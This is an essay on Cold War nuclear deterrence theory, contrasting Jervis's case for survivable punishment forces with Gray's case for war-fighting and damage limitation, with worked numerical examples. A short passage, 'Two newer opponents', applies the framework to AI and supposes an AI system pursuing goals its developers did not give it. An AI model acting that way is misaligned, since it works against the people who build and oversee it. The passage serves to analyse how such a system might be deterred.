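# Punishment-only deterrence versus war-fighting and damage-limitation forces, from nuclear strategy to AI opponents

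## Two ways to deter and the forces each one requires

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent from doing something by making it expect to end up worse off if it does. States have long practised it, but nuclear weapons led strategists to develop a theory of it, and they have disputed since the 1950s which forces it requires. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued that a nuclear force able to survive an attack and punish the attacker is enough. Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued that a state also needs forces that can defeat the opponent's aims and limit the damage it can do. The answer affects how many weapons a state buys, where it aims them, and whether missile defences and shelters are sensible or dangerous. It also affects how to deter two opponents that neither man was writing about during the Cold War, a state that is developing advanced AI and an AI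 system that acts for itself. Some steps in the two arguments depend on cities, missiles and Soviet leaders, but others may apply to these opponents too.

### First strikes, second strikes and targets

A first strike is a nuclear attack on an opponent that has not yet used its own nuclear weapons, usually meant to destroy many of them. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with its surviving weapons. A second-strike force is one that can survive an attack and retaliate. Missile submarines at sea are the standard example, since an attacker cannot easily find them all at once, and bombers parked at a known airfield are the standard counterexample. The strength of a second-strike force depends on how many weapons survive. For example, if a state with 1,000 weapons loses 95% of them, it can retaliate with 50, while a state with 200 that loses 10% can retaliate with 180.

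A state has an assured destruction capability if the weapons that survive a first strike can still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker's society. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when war seems possible. Vulnerable weapons undermine it because their owner has a reason to use them before losing them.

Strategists also sort nuclear attacks by target. Counterforce is attack on the opponent's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons and their command. Countervalue is attack on cities, industry and other non-military things the opponent values. The terms describe targets more than weapons, but counterforce is much harder because, unlike a city, a missile silo is small and armoured and may be empty by the time the warhead arrives.

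Advocates of minimum deterrence want only as many weapons as a survivable threat of punishment requires. The introduction to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in Air & Space Forces Magazine (1959) summed up their case with the line "you can't blow a man's brains out twice". On this view, if 500 hydrogen bombs can devastate the Soviet Union, it matters little whether the Soviets can hit back with 5,000. The magazine dismissed this as a facile way to save money, which is a complaint about motives. A better objection is that the argument holds only if the small force survives, and an opponent with 5,000 bombs might destroy most of the 500 before they leave the ground.

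In *Remembrance of Things Past*, Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub (2010) proposed sizing such a force by a rule they called proportional deterrence. The defender needs enough surviving weapons to do damage roughly equal to what the aggressor could gain by conquering the defender. For France facing the Soviet Union, they put "the equivalent of France" at about 50 million people, or strikes on 100 to 150 major Soviet cities. In their view, more weapons beyond roughly that level soon add little.

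### Snyder's distinction

Glenn Snyder, another American political scientist, distinguished two ways of deterring in a 1959 monograph for Princeton University and developed the theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to achieve its aim, while deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation whether or not the act succeeds. If an attacker wants a border province, minefields and tank divisions deter by denial when the attacker believes they would defeat its invasion. A threat to burn the attacker's cities deters by punishment, even if everyone expects the province to fall within a week.

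Before nuclear weapons, a state that could beat an invader could generally also deter one. Nuclear weapons separated the two abilities. In the Cold War article *Deterrence, Defense, and Disengagement* (Cambridge University Press, online 2011), Snyder wrote that perhaps the central dilemma of national security policy was that these weapons were so potent for deterrence but so doubtful for defense, by which he meant fighting a war with tolerable losses once deterrence had failed.

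Denial is the more credible threat, but nuclear punishment threatens more damage. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* draws this comparison from Snyder's 1959 monograph. An attacker facing denial will very probably meet resistance, because the defender has every reason to fight for its own territory, but the attacker's losses would be fairly low and fairly easy to estimate in advance. Nuclear punishment would cause enormous losses that are harder to estimate, but the attacker has reason to doubt that the defender would carry it out, since doing so would invite the same in return.

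Yamashita reports that Snyder did not think the line between denial and punishment was perfectly sharp. An army that holds its ground also punishes the attacker by killing its soldiers. A nuclear strike on railway junctions both punishes a country and slows its invasion. Denial forces can also make the threat of punishment more believable. Snyder's example was American troops stationed on a European border as a tripwire, because an attack that killed them would make it harder for Washington to stand aside.

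Yamashita then treats denial as basically a task for conventional forces and punishment as one for strategic nuclear forces. That fits NATO's position in the Cold War, but it is too narrow a definition, since a nuclear weapon can be used for denial against an invading armoured column and conventional bombers can punish by raiding a city. The distinction depends on whether the threat reduces the attacker's chance of success or increases the harm it would suffer, so it can apply where nobody is threatening to use a nuclear weapon.

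### The attacker's calculation

A short piece of arithmetic makes the difference exact. Let V be the value of the objective to the attacker and p the chance of attaining it. Let C be the cost of the punishment and q the chance that the defender carries it out. Attack pays when

pV > qC

All four quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so a defender influences them only as far as the attacker notices and believes what the defender has done. Denial lowers p, while punishment affects C and q.

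In an invented example, an attacker gains V = 100 if its attack succeeds and loses C = 1,000 if it is punished. If the attacker puts its chance of success, p, at 80%, its expected gain is 80, and attacking is no longer worthwhile once the chance of punishment, q, exceeds 8%. If stronger defences cut p to 20%, the expected gain falls to 20 and the break-even q to 2%. If the attacker puts q at 5%, its expected loss from punishment is 50, so the attack is worth +30 when p is 80% and −30 when p is 20%.

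Both camps can find support here. When the punishment is ten times the size of the prize, even a threat that the attacker thinks is 90% likely to be a bluff is enough to deter, which is the main argument for relying on punishment. But an attacker that thinks a bluff is 95% likely goes ahead unless something lowers p. The proportional rule of Forsyth and colleagues looks more demanding, because if C only equals V, deterrence holds only when q is greater than p. That condition may be reasonable for a country facing its own conquest, whose threat to retaliate is easy to believe, but it is much less reasonable for a country threatening to retaliate on another's behalf.

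The formula assigns zero value to both failure and doing nothing, and it assumes the attacker keeps the prize even if it is punished. Yamashita gives a version from the political scientist Alexander George in which the attacker gains the benefit only if there is no retaliation. That change hardly matters with a punishment this large, but the value of doing nothing matters much more. Forsyth and colleagues describe deterrence as a comparison between defying a demand and complying with it, and compliance can be painful. An attacker that expects to lose 40 by waiting, because a rival is overtaking it or its regime is crumbling, will accept a higher risk of punishment.

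| Break-even q (invented numbers, V = 100, C = 1,000) | p = 0.8 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 8% | 2% |
| Attacker loses the prize if punished | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Attacker expects to lose 40 by waiting | 12% | 6% |

*Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) analyzes a game in which a defender divides limited resources between denial and punishment, and an aggressor then chooses between war and the status quo. In the model, punishment has a constant return because even a weak party can hurt civilians. The return on denial rises and then falls, because a small army achieves almost nothing against a big one and a dominant army gains little from getting bigger.

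In Nakao's numerical illustration, the aggressor has two units of fighting strength, and each unit the defender puts into punishment adds 20 percentage points to the chance of peace. His formula implies that the first unit put into denial adds only 11 points, the second 39 and the third 27. A defender with less than about 1.5 units should therefore put everything into punishment. One with between about 1.5 and 2.9 units should put everything into denial, and a stronger one should put anything beyond that into punishment. Nakao gives North Korea as an example of a weak defender, Germany, Italy and Japan as middling ones, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as strong ones.

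The return on denial rises and then falls, so a half-built defence may achieve very little. But the model has a major gap as a guide to the dispute between Jervis and Gray. It assumes that punishment follows automatically whenever war breaks out, so in effect q is 1, while most of the argument about nuclear punishment is about whether anyone would believe that.

### Where damage limitation enters

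Damage limitation means reducing the harm an opponent can do in a war, by destroying its weapons, intercepting them or protecting the population. It reduces the harm the defender expects to suffer if it carries out its threat and the opponent strikes back. A defender with less to fear from the reply may be readier to act, and an attacker that sees this may raise its estimate of q. A fallout shelter in Ohio does not stop a Soviet tank army from reaching the Rhine, however, so damage limitation does not itself lower p.

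The effect matters most for extended deterrence, which means deterring attacks on allies as well as on oneself. Defense Priorities (2025), a think tank that wants the United States to drop such commitments where it can, argues that a nuclear guarantee is hard to believe because the guarantor risks annihilation for another country, and harder still when the ally's fate is not vital to the guarantor. The policy conclusion is contestable, but strategists on both sides of the older dispute recognised the problem. NATO's conventional forces in Europe were weaker than the Soviet Union's, so the alliance relied on an American nuclear threat that became harder to believe once Soviet weapons could reach American cities. Yamashita quotes Jervis on the stability-instability paradox, in which both sides can take more chances with smaller uses of force when neither expects the other to start an all-out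 nuclear war.

One response is to restore some credibility through damage limitation. Yamashita cites the Japanese analyst Shinichi Ogawa, who argued that the American nuclear umbrella depends on a threat to escalate, that this threat requires an ability to limit damage, and that counterforce is the most effective way to limit damage. A more ambitious aim is escalation dominance, which means having an advantage over the opponent at every higher level of fighting, so that the opponent gains nothing by escalating.

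How far damage limitation raises q is uncertain, and much of the disagreement over damage limitation is about this. Suppose an ally is worth 100 to the defender, a nuclear strike would certainly save it, and the opponent's reply would do the defender 1,000 in harm. Carrying out the threat would make no sense, even if defences halved that harm to 500. They would have to prevent more than 90% of it to make the strike worthwhile, so if leaders act only on this calculation, defences that prevent less add no credibility. But leaders do not always calculate this way, wars get out of hand, and deterrence depends on the attacker's guess at q. With p at 0.8 the break-even is 8%, so defences that raised the guess from 6% to 9% would leave the attacker expecting a net loss.

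Damage limitation has a second purpose that does not depend on q, which is to reduce deaths if war comes anyway through accident or miscalculation. But when an opponent has the same forces, they reduce C and so weaken the other side's deterrent. If they halve the punishment the attacker expects, from 1,000 to 500, the break-even q at p = 0.8 doubles to 16%.

War-fighting means being able to conduct a nuclear war towards some purpose, with choices to make along the way, after deterrence has failed. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, an early paper from RAND, the research organisation that advised the US Air Force, argued that the country could not simply choose between "city-busting" and counterforce, because it needed both to deter a general war and to be able to fight one. The paper called for alternative plans for the very different ways a war might begin, and for a network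 of forces that could survive and stay in communication "for days, not hours or minutes". A hardened command post in such a network serves war-fighting, but does not by itself protect a city or hold territory.

Denial and punishment don't correspond well to counterforce and countervalue, though writers on both sides of the debate equate them. Forsyth and colleagues, who think large arsenals add little, say that strategists generally called denial strategies counterforce and punishment strategies countervalue. Nakao equates the pairs in a footnote. Counterforce includes destroying an army before it can take Hamburg, which is denial. It also includes destroying missiles in their silos, which limits damage to the defender's cities but need not stop the army.

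Peter Dutton's introduction to *Deterrence* (2022), by Ayer, Raymond and colleagues, presents Gray's programme of civil defence, air defence, missile defence and offensive forces as a form of denial. Whether it counts as denial depends on what the attacker wants. Dutton describes a Soviet theory of victory in which the Soviet Union would destroy the United States, its chief rival, and emerge damaged but victorious. Forces that let the United States survive would lower p for that aim, but not for a Soviet attempt to seize West Germany. Dutton remarks that Gray does not say how the strategy would work for allies.

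### US doctrine in outline

American policy has leaned towards each approach at different times. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, announced a "no-cities" approach that put military targets first, but by the middle of the decade he was using assured destruction to judge how large a force to buy. In 1974 James Schlesinger, one of his successors, introduced limited nuclear options. President Carter's 1980 directive set out the countervailing strategy, which aimed to convince Soviet leaders that no level of nuclear war could bring them victory as they defined it. The Reagan administration built on that directive and in 1983 began a large missile-defence research programme.

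### Two newer opponents

The same formula applies to an AI opponent, but some of its terms are harder to specify. A state developing advanced AI has a territory and a government, as the Soviet Union did, and V is whatever advantage it expects from getting there first. One proposal for deterring such a state is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states threaten to sabotage bids for AI dominance. An AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not give it has no cities or population. It is not obvious what C would be for such a system, or who could make a threat it had reason to believe.

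## The argument that a survivable threat of punishment is enough

Jervis argued that once two countries can each destroy the other in retaliation, being stronger no longer protects either of them. He made this case in the article *Why nuclear superiority doesn't matter* (1979) and developed it in two books, *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) and *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989).

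In the article Jervis mostly sided with assured destruction over flexible response, his term for nuclear forces that a president could use in limited ways in many kinds of military emergency. Critics of assured destruction complained that the threat was not credible and that its failure would be a catastrophe, while opponents of flexible response called it expensive, ineffective and dangerous.

### Why superiority stops protecting people

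In 1940 the German army had to defeat the French army before it could do as it liked in Paris, so a stronger French army would have protected Parisians. A country with nuclear missiles can destroy its opponent's cities even while losing the war, provided some of its weapons survive. Jervis concluded that no one can win an all-out nuclear war. In an article published shortly before the 1989 book, he borrowed the political scientist John Mueller's phrase that no one could "profit from it".

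The idea goes back to the American strategist Bernard Brodie. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), written when only the United States had the bomb, he said that the military's main purpose had until then been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". Nina Tannenwald quotes him in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of essays on Jervis's book written thirty years after it appeared.

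Jervis insisted that mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is a fact and not a policy. Charles Glaser, a specialist in nuclear strategy who also contributed to Gavin's roundtable, explains that a country in MAD can still aim at military targets or plan limited strikes, and may have good reasons to. Jervis claims that such plans don't free the country from MAD. Many criticisms of assured destruction are really criticisms of a policy of firing everything at cities, which his argument does not require.

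Glaser's figures show why it is so hard for a superpower to escape retaliation by striking first. The United States and the Soviet Union each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads during the Cold War, and destroying between tens and a few hundred targets would be enough to bring down a society. A first strike that destroyed 98% of 10,000 warheads would leave 200.

Neither side would then start an all-out war on purpose, but they might still fight over something smaller. Jervis argues that any such fighting carries some risk of general war, because commanders misread warnings, exceed their orders or panic. Neither side can take its cities out of danger, so both face this risk in every threat and skirmish. Having more warheads gives a side no particular reason to be calmer about the risk, so the side that cares more about the issue, or whose leaders are more willing to run risks, will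 tend to hold out longer.

Jervis thought the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fitted this account, although the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. He wrote that the more historians learned about the crisis, the more it looked like a compromise. Kennedy was unwilling to push the Soviets as hard as he could without offering any inducements if that meant using force, or even prolonging the confrontation.

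If the theory is right, the superpowers should remain at peace, crises should be rare, and neither side should press its bargaining advantages to the limit. The status quo should be fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes should depend little on who has more weapons. Governments have often not behaved this way, which counts against the theory as a description of what they do.

Jervis blamed what he called conventionalization, the habit of thinking about nuclear war with ideas that made sense before nuclear weapons existed. Destroying as many enemy weapons as possible makes sense in a conventional war, since a destroyed tank can't advance. It was also the US military's basic plan for general nuclear war, although it would not have saved American society from devastating retaliation. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*, he criticized the countervailing strategy of 1980 on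 these grounds.

The charge explains a good deal, but deterrence depends on the attacker's own estimates. If Soviet leaders believed that superiority would make Americans back down, superiority would matter even if they were wrong. Jervis recognized this, and observed that many American planners thought superiority useless in itself but necessary because the Soviets took it seriously, and that such arguments perpetuate themselves. He seems right that each side was partly teaching the other to care about numbers, but it doesn't follow that one side could safely stop caring on its own.

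### The threat that leaves something to chance

The familiar objection to relying on punishment is that carrying it out would be irrational. An American president who attacked Soviet cities after West Germany had fallen would have lost American cities in return without recovering West Germany.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, answered this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with what he called the threat that leaves something to chance. The president can threaten to do something that might lead to a general war, such as sending troops into a fight that neither government fully controls, rather than threaten to start one deliberately. A leader who would never choose certain catastrophe may well choose a small risk of it, and the opponent has reason to believe that he would.

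Suppose that each side would lose 10,000 in a general war and that an ally is worth 100 to both the attacker and the defender. If the attacker puts its chance of success at 80%, its expected gain is 80, so attacking is no longer worthwhile once the risk of general war exceeds 0.8%. If the defender deliberately started a general war to save the ally, it would lose 10,000 to keep 100. But a 0.9% risk of war is an expected loss of only 90, so standing firm at that risk is worthwhile if it would save the ally. At the same risk, the attacker has an expected loss of 10 from attacking. This is why Jervis thought that small doubts about control could deter large aggression.

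The expected costs are the same kind of quantity as qC in the earlier formula, where q was the chance that the defender would choose to punish. Here q includes the chance of a war that nobody wanted, which the defender's good sense does not reduce to zero.

Schelling applied the idea to West Berlin, which lay about 100 miles inside Soviet-controlled territory and was surrounded by far larger enemy forces. In July 1961 President Kennedy took a paper by Schelling with him as weekend reading on the crisis. As Gavin recounts, Schelling thought that the Soviets would not believe an early threat of all-out attack, and that using nuclear weapons to win a local battle would achieve little. If the United States used any, he thought it should do so to raise the risk, in "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining", and that destroying the target would be incidental. Kennedy's national security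 adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted that the paper had made a deep impression on the president.

Gavin doubts that such a strike could have worked as intended. The Soviets might have mistaken it for the start of a full attack and fired their own weapons before losing them. A president who foresaw this might have been tempted to strike massively first, or might never have used nuclear weapons at all. This is a strong objection to firing nuclear weapons as signals, but a weaker one to the claim that shared risk deters, because the possibility of a fatal misreading is what should make an attacker hesitate. But the defender still has to be willing, or at least look willing, to take that risk.

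### How much destruction is enough

If the threat of punishment is enough, a state needs only the smallest force that can deter, and weapons beyond that minimum add little. This is the rule of minimum deterrence. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a stronger claim, quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one". Neither version specifies how many weapons the minimum is.

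McNamara's Pentagon set a standard for how much destruction US forces had to be able to inflict. An official paper at the National Security Archive set the goal of being able to destroy the Soviet Union and Communist China "as viable societies". For the Soviet Union, defence officials took this to mean killing 20 to 25% of the population and destroying 50% of industry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* gives the figures behind the standard, from a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. McNamara used the same figures in his annual statements to Congress, including the fiscal 1969 statement he presented in early 1968.

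| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% (about 52 million) | 72% |

The second hundred warheads would kill about 15 million more people, fewer than half as many as the first hundred, and add only 13 percentage points of industrial damage. Returns diminish because the first warheads go to the biggest cities and factories. Beyond 200, damage kept rising, but by much less for each dollar spent. In his public speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that 400 warheads would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. His industrial figure is lower than the one Enthoven and Smith give for 100 warheads, so presumably the estimates rest on different assumptions or he was being cautious. Either way, a few hundred delivered warheads met the standard.

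The standard was less scientific than the table. Enthoven and Smith called it a judgment by the secretary of defence that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted. That does not show what Soviet leaders would have found unacceptable. Testimony from the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) cites officials of the period as saying that the standard's primary purpose was to provide a fairly easy answer to how much force was enough. It was clearly useful for stopping the armed services from asking for more missiles, but the level of destruction it set may have been far higher than was needed to deter Soviet leaders or, for some leaders in some crises, too low.

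The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* records McNamara's view that nuclear forces should be able to destroy the enemy's capability to wage war, as well as retaliate, so as to limit damage to the United States. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he treated assured destruction as a requirement. He was open to damage limitation that would help in many cases but rejected a programme to keep American deaths very low against any Soviet attack, calling that goal "probably infeasible".

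### Survivability has to be earned

All these figures count only warheads that arrive. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), Albert Wohlstetter attacked the assumption that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. He argued that a threat to retaliate could fail at any of several stages. A country had to be able to afford to keep its retaliatory force running year after year in peacetime, and the force had to survive the enemy's attack. Someone had to decide to retaliate and communicate the decision. The bombers or missiles then had to reach enemy territory, get through its air defences and destroy their targets despite any shelters or evacuation.

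A country that needs to deliver 200 warheads must own 500 if half its force survives a first strike and 80% of the survivors reach their targets. If only 10% survives, it must own 2,500. Moving weapons to submarines or dispersing them may therefore do more for deterrence than building hundreds more, and a country that neglects such protection may lose its deterrent even if its arsenal stays the same size.

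Jervis may have been too optimistic in treating survivable forces on both sides as more or less permanent once the superpowers had them. In Gavin's roundtable, Austin Long argues that MAD is a variable, not a constant. Glaser thinks that rich and technically capable states can probably preserve it, but he allows that it may take more effort than Jervis expected. The theory also doesn't cover countries that lack second-strike forces, so whether the United States should build defences against North Korea, for instance, needs a separate argument.

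The smaller an arsenal is, the smaller the share of it an attacker must destroy to escape unacceptable damage. If 200 surviving warheads are enough to inflict that damage, an attacker facing 10,000 must destroy more than 98% of them, while an attacker facing 500 must destroy only a little over 60%. Cold War retaliation was so hard to prevent partly because of the excess weapons that advocates of minimum deterrence want to give up.

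### A 500-warhead proposal and its critics

Kristensen, Norris and Oelrich (2009), in *From Counterforce to Minimal Deterrence*, proposed such a force as a stage on the way to abolishing nuclear weapons. Its only mission would be to deter nuclear attack on the United States or its allies. The American stockpile would fall from about 5,200 warheads in 2009 to about 500 in 2025. Most of these would be bombs for aircraft or warheads on 200 single-warhead land-based missiles. The bombers would not normally carry nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to give up counterforce altogether and instead target infrastructure that supplies war industries, such as refineries, metal works and power plants, while avoiding cities as far as possible.

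They tested the idea on twelve sites in Russia, using a Defense Department computer model. With 100-kiloton warheads, roughly the yield of the most common American type, the simulated attack caused 1.2 million casualties, including about 249,000 deaths. With 10-kiloton warheads, it caused about 187,000 casualties, including about 62,000 deaths. They recommended modifying existing warheads to yield about ten kilotons or less.

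McNamara's standard called for killing roughly 50 million people or more, about 800 times the toll in the 10-kiloton case. The proposal allows for larger strikes than the twelve-site example, but much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what an attacker could gain. Cold War planners assumed that the whole world might be at stake. Kristensen and colleagues assume that conventional forces deter conventional war, so nuclear retaliation only has to cancel whatever extra advantage an enemy might gain by turning the war nuclear. If that advantage is small enough, the loss of a dozen major industrial plants might well outweigh it.

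The plan's weakness is that too few weapons might survive a first strike. It would retire all missile submarines by 2025, because the authors regard them as offensive weapons and an obstacle to verification. Yet they also write that invulnerable submarines are the reason Russia has no hope of disarming the United States. Without them, Russia could aim two warheads at each of the 200 silos and still have 1,150 of the 1,550 deployed warheads permitted by the 2010 New START treaty. If 10% of the missiles survived, the United States would have 20 low-yield warheads and whatever bombers had escaped. The plan therefore fails Wohlstetter's test if the United States adopts it alone, though it might work if Russia also cut its forces and gave up the ability to strike silos, as the authors hope.

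A study team led by Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, gave the fullest reply to such proposals. James Schlesinger chaired its senior reviewers. In *Minimum Deterrence*, Payne (2013) lists eight propositions that advocates tend to rely on and rejects them all as false, implausible or self-contradictory. Against the proposition that submarines will stay invulnerable for decades, Payne replies that an enemy facing only a few submarines would work harder to find them. That is a fair warning about a submarine-only force, but it does not apply to the 2009 proposal, which includes no submarines.

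Payne's best point is that nobody can know that a small force will deter every opponent. Leaders differ, and some may value their own survival and their instruments of power more than their cities or factories. Threatening what they value could take more weapons, of more kinds, especially if the United States had to deter several countries at once. But if deterrence is this unpredictable, nobody can know that 1,550 warheads will deter every opponent either. The argument supports keeping options open, but it doesn't establish how many are worth paying for. Payne thinks large cuts would save little, since many of an arsenal's costs don't depend on the number of warheads.

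Payne also argues that the arsenal has two purposes besides deterrence, reassuring allies and limiting damage if deterrence fails, and that these may require separate forces. An advocate of minimum deterrence must either reject those goals or show that the smaller force meets them. But like Schelling and Jervis, Payne attributes the special deterrent effect of nuclear weapons to the belief that their consequences are uncontrollable and incalculable. Jervis gave a similar reason for thinking that superiority adds so little.

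### Allies and lesser stakes

The weakest step in Jervis's argument is the claim that shared risk also protects things the defender values less than its own survival. The defender runs the same risk as the attacker, so it will accept only a limited risk for a lesser interest. In the example with a loss of 10,000 from general war, the attacker holds back only if the risk of war exceeds 0.8%, while the defender will accept up to 1% for an ally worth 100. The threat therefore works only if the risk is between those limits. If the ally is worth 50, the defender will accept at most 0.5%, which is too low to deter the attacker.

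| Invented values (general war costs each side 10,000) | Risk needed to deter | Most risk the defender accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ally worth 100 to both, attacker's chance of success 80% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Ally worth 100 to attacker and 50 to defender, chance of success 80% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Ally worth 100 to attacker and 50 to defender, chance of success 20% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Minor stake worth 10 to both, chance of success 80% | 0.08% | 0.1% |

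By this argument, a minor stake isn't harder to protect just because it is minor, since the attacker wants it less too. The outcome depends on which side wants it more. But no leader can tell a 0.08% risk of general war from a 0.1% risk, so for minor stakes the outcome may depend on temperament and guesswork.

Jervis's answer is reasonable where the defender's troops are already in place as a tripwire, since the attacker must then make the first dangerous move. Defenders also often care more about keeping what they have than attackers care about taking it. A defender can also raise its own stake. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, thought West Berlin had little material value, but he expected that abandoning it would shake European confidence in every other American promise. Gavin argues that only the nuclear threat made a guarantee of the city possible. The guarantee held, though it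 did not settle the dispute.

Kristensen and colleagues are more sceptical about using nuclear threats to prevent conventional war. They list cases in which countries fought or attacked nuclear powers, including China's entry into the Korean War, Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands and Iraq's missile attacks on Israel. These cases count against a general claim that nuclear weapons prevent war, but less against Jervis, whose theory requires both sides to have second-strike forces. Argentina had no nuclear weapons, so the Falklands conflict could not have escalated unintentionally into a nuclear exchange.

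An attacker that moves in small steps is a more serious problem for Jervis's argument. Suppose general war would be a loss of 10,000 for the attacker, and seizing a territory worth 100 in one attack has an 80% chance of success and a 1% risk of general war. The attacker expects to gain 80 and lose 100, so it holds back. If it can take the same territory in ten pieces worth 10 each, with the same chance of success and a 0.05% risk of general war each time, it expects to gain 8 and lose 5 at every step, so it goes ahead.

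Jervis thought that as long as escalation was neither impossible nor certain, denial at lower levels of violence was "neither necessary nor terribly helpful". Glaser, who accepts most of the theory, thinks this goes a bit too far and that conventional denial may be more useful than Jervis implied. The numbers support Glaser in the case of an ally that the attacker values more than the defender does. Cutting the attacker's chance of success from 80% to 20% lowers the risk needed for deterrence from 0.8% to 0.2%, a level that a defender who values the ally at 50 would accept. The same cut would stop the attacker that moves in small steps, because its gain from each step would then be 2 and its loss 5.

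## The argument for forces that can win a war and limit damage

When an attacker cares more about an ally than the ally's defender does, one response is to build stronger conventional forces. Gray proposed instead to limit the damage the defender would suffer in a nuclear war. He thought the United States might have to use nuclear weapons first to save its allies, and that no president would dare to while American cities were vulnerable to retaliation. He concluded that the country needed offensive forces that could defeat the Soviet Union and defences that would let American society survive the retaliation.

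Gray made this case in *Nuclear Strategy* (1979), an article in *International Security*. Gray and Payne presented it to readers of *Foreign Policy* in *Victory is Possible* (1980), and Gray developed it in most detail in *Nuclear Strategy and National Style* (1981), a report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency. By then Harvard's Kennedy School was asking students to compare his 1979 article with Jervis's article from the same year. Gray dismissed the idea that there was no correct answer and claimed that the posture he recommended was objectively correct, given American foreign policy, the nature of the Soviet Union and what was technically feasible.

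### A plan for when deterrence fails

Gray started from the premise that no policy of deterrence can be certain to work forever. If deterrence failed, he argued in the 1979 article, a president would have to surrender or carry on without a clear strategy. Burning Soviet cities would achieve nothing once the threat to burn them had failed. The government therefore had to decide on its war aims in peacetime, because without them nobody could say what a nuclear strike was supposed to accomplish.

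In *The Idea of Strategic Superiority* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1982), Gray said that the United States wins if it attains its political objectives and the Soviet Union does not attain its own. In 1956, the American official Paul Nitze had defined winning only by comparing the two sides' positions after the war. Gray's definition is stricter, because a country can end a war better off than a ruined opponent without getting anything it fought for. His 1982 definition leaves out the damage the United States would suffer, but in 1981 he had written that winning meant defeating Soviet military power while holding damage to North America to a tolerable level.

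Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, complains that critics portrayed Gray as an enthusiast for nuclear war. According to Payne, Gray always aimed to prevent nuclear war and doubted that one would stay limited. The editors of *Foreign Policy* chose the title "Victory is Possible" without asking the authors. Payne seems right about Gray's purpose, but Gray also wrote that superiority literally meant the ability to win a war if pressed, and he thought this ability was what would deter an enemy.

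Louis René Beres replied to the strategists in *Victory Is Not Possible* (1983) that a war should be fought for some post-war benefit and that a nuclear war would yield none. He also thought that plans for fighting one would deter the Soviets no better than the existing strategy did. The first objection applies to the decision to start a nuclear war, but a president already in one still has better and worse choices.

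This first step is hard to dispute, but Gray needed a further argument to justify missile defences and the ability to defeat the Soviet Union. The most useful plan might be one for stopping the war quickly, which requires working communications, some weapons held in reserve and an offer the other side could accept. A country that accepts mutual assured destruction as a fact can have all of these.

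### The president as the one deterred

Gray thought that preventing a Soviet attack on American cities was the easiest task the nuclear forces had. He considered protecting allies harder because the Soviet Union was close to both Western Europe and the Persian Gulf, could move troops between them along shorter routes, and had stronger conventional forces. If a war in either place went badly, an American president would have to decide whether to strike the Soviet homeland, and would have to ask, "Am I deterred?" In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, Soviet leaders had to decide whether to run an American naval blockade.

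With American society undefended, he expected the answer to be yes. According to this self-deterrence argument, a president who knows that a nuclear strike will bring 100 million American casualties in return will not order it, however many warheads are available, and Soviet leaders who understand this will discount the threat. In the formula, q is low because of what the defender stands to lose, so raising C by aiming more weapons at Soviet cities does little to strengthen deterrence.

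Gray did not think that starting with a limited strike solved the problem either. He considered it "profoundly imprudent" to begin a small nuclear war without being able to wage, survive and recover from a large one, since the Soviet Union might respond with its full war plan. He therefore insisted on escalation dominance. He also wanted forces that could do more than deter, because they might have to compel the Soviet Union to recall armies that were winning, which is usually harder than persuading it not to send them.

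Gray made two concessions that narrow the argument considerably. He respected the logic of anyone who wanted a small force aimed at perhaps the 100 largest Soviet urban areas, provided they also wanted the United States to give up most of its overseas commitments. He also accepted that nuclear forces would have a much smaller role if NATO's conventional forces could defeat most local attacks. He rejected withdrawal because it would leave the Soviet Union dominating everything outside the Americas. He argued against relying on conventional forces by pointing again to geography, and to allies who disliked anything that made a war in Europe look safer to fight. He also cited the defence writer Richard Burt, who thought strong conventional defences might give the Soviets a reason to use nuclear weapons.

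These difficulties are real, but they aren't obviously worse than those of defending the whole United States against a nuclear attack. In 1982 Gray himself called NATO's acceptance of conventional inferiority "a matter of Western choice". His argument for damage limitation is therefore strongest for an alliance that has already decided not to pay for denial on the ground.

Jervis would also reply that shared risk deters without anyone having to order the suicidal strike. Gray stated this view fairly and allowed that it might be true. He also allowed that the West "might muddle through with theoretically inadequate forces", but he thought it irresponsible to plan on that basis. That is a sensible enough instinct for a planner, but whether it justifies building forces that can win a war and limit damage depends on what those forces cost and whether they work.

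### How many deaths are tolerable

If fear of the reply is what stops a president from acting, the remedy is to reduce the reply. Gray wanted several programmes working together and put his faith in no single one:

- Anti-submarine forces would hunt Soviet missile submarines, and American missiles would strike Soviet weapons before launch.
- Interceptors would have up to four shots at each arriving warhead, two above the atmosphere and two inside it.
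- Air defences would deal with bombers.
- Evacuation, shelters and hardened factories would reduce the harm from whatever got through, and stockpiles and plans would help the country recover.

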